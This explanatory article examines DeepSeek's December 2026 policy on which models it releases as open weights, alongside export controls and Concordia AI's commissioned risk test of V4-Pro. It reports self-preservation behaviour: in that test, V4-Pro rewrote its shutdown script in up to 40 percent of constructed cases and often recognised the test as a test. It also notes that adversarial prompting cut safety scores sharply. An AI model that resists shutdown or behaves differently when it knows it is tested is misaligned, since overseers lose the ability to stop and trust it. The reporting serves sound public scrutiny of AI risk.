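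American critics saw the reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek as a failure to deal with threats that export controls could have reduced. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the United States was stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) nonetheless called the delay, if true, a positive signal. The committee's approval means Washington could presumably blacklist DeepSeek quickly if relations with Beijing worsened.

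Listing DeepSeek would cut it off from American suppliers but would not prevent Americans from using its models, because the list controls what they send to a company, not what they download from it. Washington has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China since October 2022, though it has changed the limit several times. A listing would also require suppliers to get a licence to sell DeepSeek less powerful chips or American software.

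Liang attributes DeepSeek's gap with its American rivals mainly to a lack of computing power. US export limits make Nvidia's best chips scarce and expensive for DeepSeek and push it towards Huawei's. Liang reportedly told the investors that the company could still get some "noncompliant" Nvidia chips.

The limits do less to stop DeepSeek's models from spreading. American hosts can run the weights on chips that DeepSeek is not allowed to buy, so a shortage in China hurts DeepSeek's paid service more than people who download the model. Chip limits may even encourage openness, since a lab that trails the leaders has less to lose by publishing its models.

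### What governments can still control after a release

| Measure | Status | Can it stop a release? | Whose use can it limit? | Can it limit DeepSeek's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese registration | in force since 16 October 2026 | no, it only informs the ministry | nobody's | no |
| Chinese export licence | proposed | yes, if the ministry withholds the licence | foreign users of unreleased weights | no |
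| Homeland Security order | dated 24 July 2026 | no | US civilian agencies and their suppliers | no |
| US Entity List | on hold in June 2026 | no | nobody's | yes |
| US chip export rules | in force since 2022 | no | nobody's | yes |

Only the Chinese licence could keep a finished model from the public, and it would have to do so before DeepSeek posts the files. After that, a government can order a website to take them down, but it has no list of the people who already have copies. V4-Pro's files fit on an ordinary hard drive. The model runs without contacting DeepSeek, so nobody can switch it off remotely, and anyone with a copy can retrain, compress or rename it until it no longer matches the original files.

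A court could forbid people in its own country to use or share a model, and large companies would probably obey, but copies in other countries would remain. The Chinese draft avoids this problem by exempting whatever is already public. The American order applies to machines that the government can inspect, but an agency may still not know which of its suppliers' products contain a DeepSeek model.

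## The December 2026 policy on which models may be released

DeepSeek has set its own limits on which models it opens. Like the proposed Chinese licence, they apply before it posts the weights. On the evening of 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks (harms that could reach large numbers of people at once) in the Transparency Center on its website. The file had gone from the site by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article based on copies that other people had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek had withdrawn the policy, was correcting it or had only moved the file.

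DeepSeek begins the document by reaffirming that it will keep publishing weights. It says it aims to manage the risks of open weights while keeping their benefits, and that it does not regard openness itself as a risk, as 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* for the Beijing News. Most of the rest explains how DeepSeek will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release openly.

### Four kinds of harm

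DeepSeek looks at four risk areas. It examines whether a model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and whether the model makes chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain, spread or use. It also looks at harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to influence a large population, or a few people whose decisions matter a great deal.

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or shut it down. 赵 lists the behaviour DeepSeek has in mind, including a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and building other AI systems on its own. Such behaviour could cause harm without anyone intending it.

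DeepSeek judges a model's risk by more than its abilities. It distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so, 刘 writes, and it considers what resources the model can reach and where it runs. Its testers therefore have to establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A model's tendency to behave harmlessly is less reassuring when the model can be downloaded than when it is hosted, because users can weaken that tendency with further training. Teaching a model a difficult skill it lacks takes far more work. It is therefore safer to judge the risk of deliberate misuse of open weights by a model's abilities than by its tendencies.

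DeepSeek also explicitly estimates each harm it has identified. According to 程, it records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is what the model adds to what people can already do. A model that explains a laboratory method no better than a textbook adds little, however dangerous the method is. The cumulative contribution presumably accounts for many releases that each add a little but together create a serious risk.

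### Separate approval for the service and the weights

DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately because the filters on its servers protect only the service. For every model whose weights it plans to release, it therefore runs the tests in all four areas with those filters off. This is closer to how outsiders will run the model, but they can also retrain it, and none of the reported conditions requires DeepSeek to try that before a release.

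程 describes three layers of protection. DeepSeek checks the sources of its training data, filters the text and trains the model to behave safely. It adds filters to the hosted service. For open weights, it also relies on documentation, and on licence and acceptable-use terms meant to cover all the harms in the policy.

Those terms are hard to reconcile with the MIT licence, which forbids no uses. If DeepSeek means what it wrote, it will need a more restrictive licence for future models, perhaps one like V3's. ChinaTechNews nonetheless expects it to keep the MIT licence. Criminals would ignore a more restrictive licence, but companies with lawyers would probably follow it.

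After a release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about the model and accept reports of problems. It also promises to protect unreleased weights from theft, since a thief could publish a model that DeepSeek had decided to withhold.

### The three tiers

How strict the approval is depends on how a model compares with other companies' models, specifically the strongest one anyone can download and the leading ones available only through their makers' services. DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each risk area and disregards the model's overall ranking.

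| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the ordinary safety assessment, including tests without filters |
| L2 | at least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | a red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
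| L3 | at least level with the best closed models | a red-line analysis that shows a sufficient, internally documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

The comparison with open models roughly measures what a release adds, since an attacker has little use for DeepSeek's model if a more dangerous one is already available for download. The comparison with closed models matters because, once DeepSeek matches them, publishing the weights would give everyone unfiltered access to an ability that other companies offer only with filters and the power to block users.

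For an L2 model, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, for example by first offering it through the API for a few months or giving the weights to selected researchers. Either would give people time to find problems, but DeepSeek could not undo the final release of the weights.

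DeepSeek must keep an L3 model closed unless it can show that opening the model is safe enough, whereas an L1 model can be released unless the ordinary assessment finds something wrong with it.

### The red-line analysis

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek bases its red lines on the second version of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. 观察者网 reports five kinds of red line across the four areas. The analysis estimates the residual risk after safeguards are in place and how far below the red line it lies.

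The framework defines risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that is good at finding security holes in software might run on DeepSeek's service, where filters stop many requests, or on a rented server with no filters. The threat could come from a teenager, a criminal group or the model itself. The model might only be able to point out a hole, or it might be able to break into a live network without human help. The same weights can therefore be well below the risk threshold in DeepSeek's app but very close to it as a download.

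If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技. Removing an ability is difficult when legitimate users want it too. For example, a programmer trying to find and fix a security hole needs much the same skill as someone who wants to exploit it.

DeepSeek plans to run these checks during training, at deployment and at major updates. When a safety score falls or looks abnormal, the company intends to trace the cause and change the training data or method.

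### The ethics committee and the statement with each model

An AI science and technology ethics committee supervises the policy, and any open release of an L2 or L3 model needs its approval. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It considers major changes to the policy, receives reports of risk assessments and serious incidents, and can invite outside experts.

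DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. That should make it harder for a release manager to soften a test result to meet a launch date. But the committee that decides on releases includes people from the product and operations teams, who may well want the model launched.

DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must describe the model's design, licence, intended use, known limits and training data, including how DeepSeek handled personal information in it. It must also confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including those of outside tests), and give the reasons for the release. This is more than the V4 card offered, and outsiders can test its specific claims against the downloaded model.

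### A hypothetical model

The table shows how the tiers work together, using a hypothetical model with made-up scores. A higher score means greater dangerous ability. DeepSeek would not rely on a single number for each area.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 58 | L1 |
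| Manipulation | 62 | 62 | 70 | L2 |
| Cyberattacks | 88 | 80 | 86 | L3 |

In chemistry and biology the model scores 55, and anyone can already download one that scores 60, so it is in L1. DeepSeek could open it after the ordinary assessment if this were the only area. The same is true of loss of control.

The new model only equals the best open model in manipulation, but that is enough for L2. DeepSeek would have to do the red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval. It might conclude that a second model with the same persuasive ability adds little danger, and go ahead with the release.

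The model scores 88 on cyberattacks, two points above the best closed model, so it is in L3. DeepSeek cannot release the model's chemistry abilities without its hacking abilities, because both come from the same weights. The cyberattack result alone therefore keeps the whole model closed, unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin. If, for example, the model finds more vulnerabilities than its rivals but still cannot get through a defended network by itself, DeepSeek could record the margin and the committee could approve the release. Otherwise, DeepSeek could train a less dangerous version or, if it approves the model for API use, sell it only through its API, with filters.

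Suppose that DeepSeek waits, and two months later an American company launches a closed model that scores 92. The DeepSeek model falls to L2 in cyberattacks even though its weights have not changed. If another Chinese company then releases the weights of a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model falls to L1. A refusal at L3 may therefore only delay a release, as long as other companies keep improving their models.

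If every developer judged its models against those already openly released, each open release would make the next one easier to justify. Once one company had opened a model after a careful analysis, its rivals could publish anything slightly weaker as L1 with no red-line analysis. DeepSeek's estimate of cumulative contribution might address this problem, but the tiers alone do not.

### What the tiers do to Liang's "probably"

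Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, without naming any condition. Under the policy, that model is in L1 as long as it trails the best open-weight models in the four areas, and opening it is close to routine. If it overtakes them in one area, it leaves L1 there. If it matches the best closed models in an area, it reaches L3 there and stays closed by default.

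The closer DeepSeek gets to its Western rivals, the more Liang's "probably" depends on the policy. Even a three-month lag, the smallest Liang hoped for, would usually keep a model out of L3, because the closed models would still be ahead. But a model that lags overall can still lead in one area, and the policy applies to each area separately.

This is most likely to happen first in cybersecurity, given V4.1-Flash's lead on the CyberGym test in September. If the policy had existed then and DeepSeek had relied on that test alone, it could have rated the model L2 or even L3 for cyberattacks. V4.1-Pro should be more capable, although the closed models have also improved since September.

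### Concordia AI's test of V4-Pro

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested the August version of V4-Pro with the filters on and off. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed in advance to a payment that did not depend on the result. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

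The testers examined cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compared V4-Pro with its April version and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also tried to get the model to respond less cautiously, adapting their approach to its answers. They tested the model through an API, so their results don't show how it could behave if someone retrained its weights.

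In all five areas, V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not complete an attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people with certain laboratory problems that would otherwise require expertise. It had extensive knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest model in that area. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's.

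In the result that attracted the most attention, V4-Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without filters and in 12 percent with them. The filters therefore prevented about 70 percent of this interference, but downloaded weights do not include them.

Those percentages come from situations the testers built to make resistance possible, so they do not mean that V4-Pro would resist being switched off two times in five in ordinary use. Concordia AI also warns that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a puzzle and behave worse. The testers also found that V4-Pro had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period. An inclination to avoid shutdown is much less dangerous in a model without those abilities, but it would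 be a bad trait to carry over into a more capable one.

The attacks on the model's caution are more worrying for now. They lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Filters recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With filters on, V4-Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the results are a problem for businesses that prefer to run models themselves, because they would have to build their own filters.

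The test also shows a gap in the tiers, which sort models mainly by ability. Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4-Pro would be in L1 in every area because better open models already exist, and DeepSeek could release it openly without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek would have to identify the shutdown result in its ordinary assessment, which examines what a model is inclined to do. Concordia AI stresses that weaker dangerous abilities do not necessarily make a model safer to deploy.

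### The case for keeping a dangerous model closed

DeepSeek accepts much of the argument against openly releasing a dangerous model. 刘 reports that the company thinks AI makes it much easier for people to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Many people might want to do serious harm, but few know how, and a capable enough model could supply some of the knowledge they lack. If they ran the model on their own machines, nobody else would see their requests.

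Releasing a dangerous model is also a much worse mistake than withholding a safe one, because DeepSeek cannot undo a release, while withholding a safe model delays researchers and businesses by some months.

Tests before a release may also understate what a model can do, because testers have a few weeks while users have years to find better prompts, connect the model to new tools and train it on specialised data. A model that fell just short of a dangerous ability at launch might acquire it later, and its maker could not prevent this. DeepSeek's safety margin should be wide enough to allow for such gains.

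Other Chinese companies have similar worries. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to make open releases safer by weakening their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Unlike with OpenAI or Anthropic, neither company's business depends on keeping its best models closed, so their concern is hard to dismiss as an excuse for charging more.

### The case for opening it

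DeepSeek argues that open weights make AI easier to inspect. Anyone who has them can test the model without its maker's permission, examine its inner workings and repeat someone else's experiment on exactly the same version. If V4-Pro had been closed, for example, outsiders would have lost access to it in September, when DeepSeek stopped offering it through its own API. Researchers can still check the 40 percent figure by using the published weights or a host that runs them.

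Open weights also help defenders. A bank can use a downloaded model to search its own software for holes without sending the code to another company. ChinaTechNews notes that such uses count in favour of a release under the policy, as do the safety tools that outside developers build. A filter that stops criminals from using a hosted model may also stop the bank's security staff, because a request to find a weakness looks much the same whoever makes it, and the criminals may turn to another model.

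DeepSeek also argues that open weights reduce dependence on any single provider. If three or four companies controlled all the capable models, they could decide who may use them and at what price, and a failure at one company or a government order against it could affect millions of people. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the provider goes bankrupt or withdraws from the country. Keeping AI closed for safety also requires trusting the companies that control it, and they can misuse a powerful model too.

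The balance of these arguments depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders gain a lot because they can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds, although many organisations take months to install fixes and an attacker needs only one unfixed vulnerability. The case for withholding a model is much stronger in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. For loss of control, outside study of the weights is especially valuable, at least while models are too weak to do much harm by themselves.

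DeepSeek assesses each area separately, so it can account for these differences by setting a lower red line in biology than in cybersecurity. But the tiers use the same comparison in every area. A model slightly weaker than the best open model is in L1 for both biology and cyberattacks, even though a mistake in biology would be harder to repair.

### Who checks DeepSeek

ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. This has advantages, because a fixed score soon goes out of date and a company can train its model to stay just below it. But it also leaves DeepSeek a lot of freedom. If a model beats the best closed rival on one hacking test and loses on another, DeepSeek decides which test matters more, and therefore whether the model is in L2 or L3. DeepSeek could limit that freedom without adopting a fixed score by naming the tests and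 reference models before it has the results.

The safety margin is harder still to check. DeepSeek must document it internally but has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Readers of the model card may learn only that the margin was sufficient, not how large it was or what would have been too small. 程 doubts that anyone in the industry yet knows how to quantify such a margin. Organisations that use the weights for sensitive work, particularly those subject to the European Union's AI Act, may therefore still have to do their own testing, as ChinaTechNews expects.

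DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. The committee consists of its own staff, outside experts take part only by invitation, and no outsider can veto a release. Concordia AI helped write the framework behind the red lines and also carried out the November test. It knows the subject well, but DeepSeek would benefit from a second tester that had no part in setting the red lines.

DeepSeek was more secretive in the past. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had examined the risks its models posed to public safety and social stability, and kept the results to itself. The November test was a clear improvement, because DeepSeek paid for it and accepted that unflattering numbers would be published.

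Liu doubts that companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The usual fear is that DeepSeek would publish a dangerous model to win users or please its staff, who are proud of giving models away, but it could also withhold a safe model to make money. A model reaches L3 only when it matches the best closed models in some area, which is also when DeepSeek could charge the most for it. If the committee kept such a model closed, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was safety or money, because the analysis that would settle the question is in DeepSeek's internal files.
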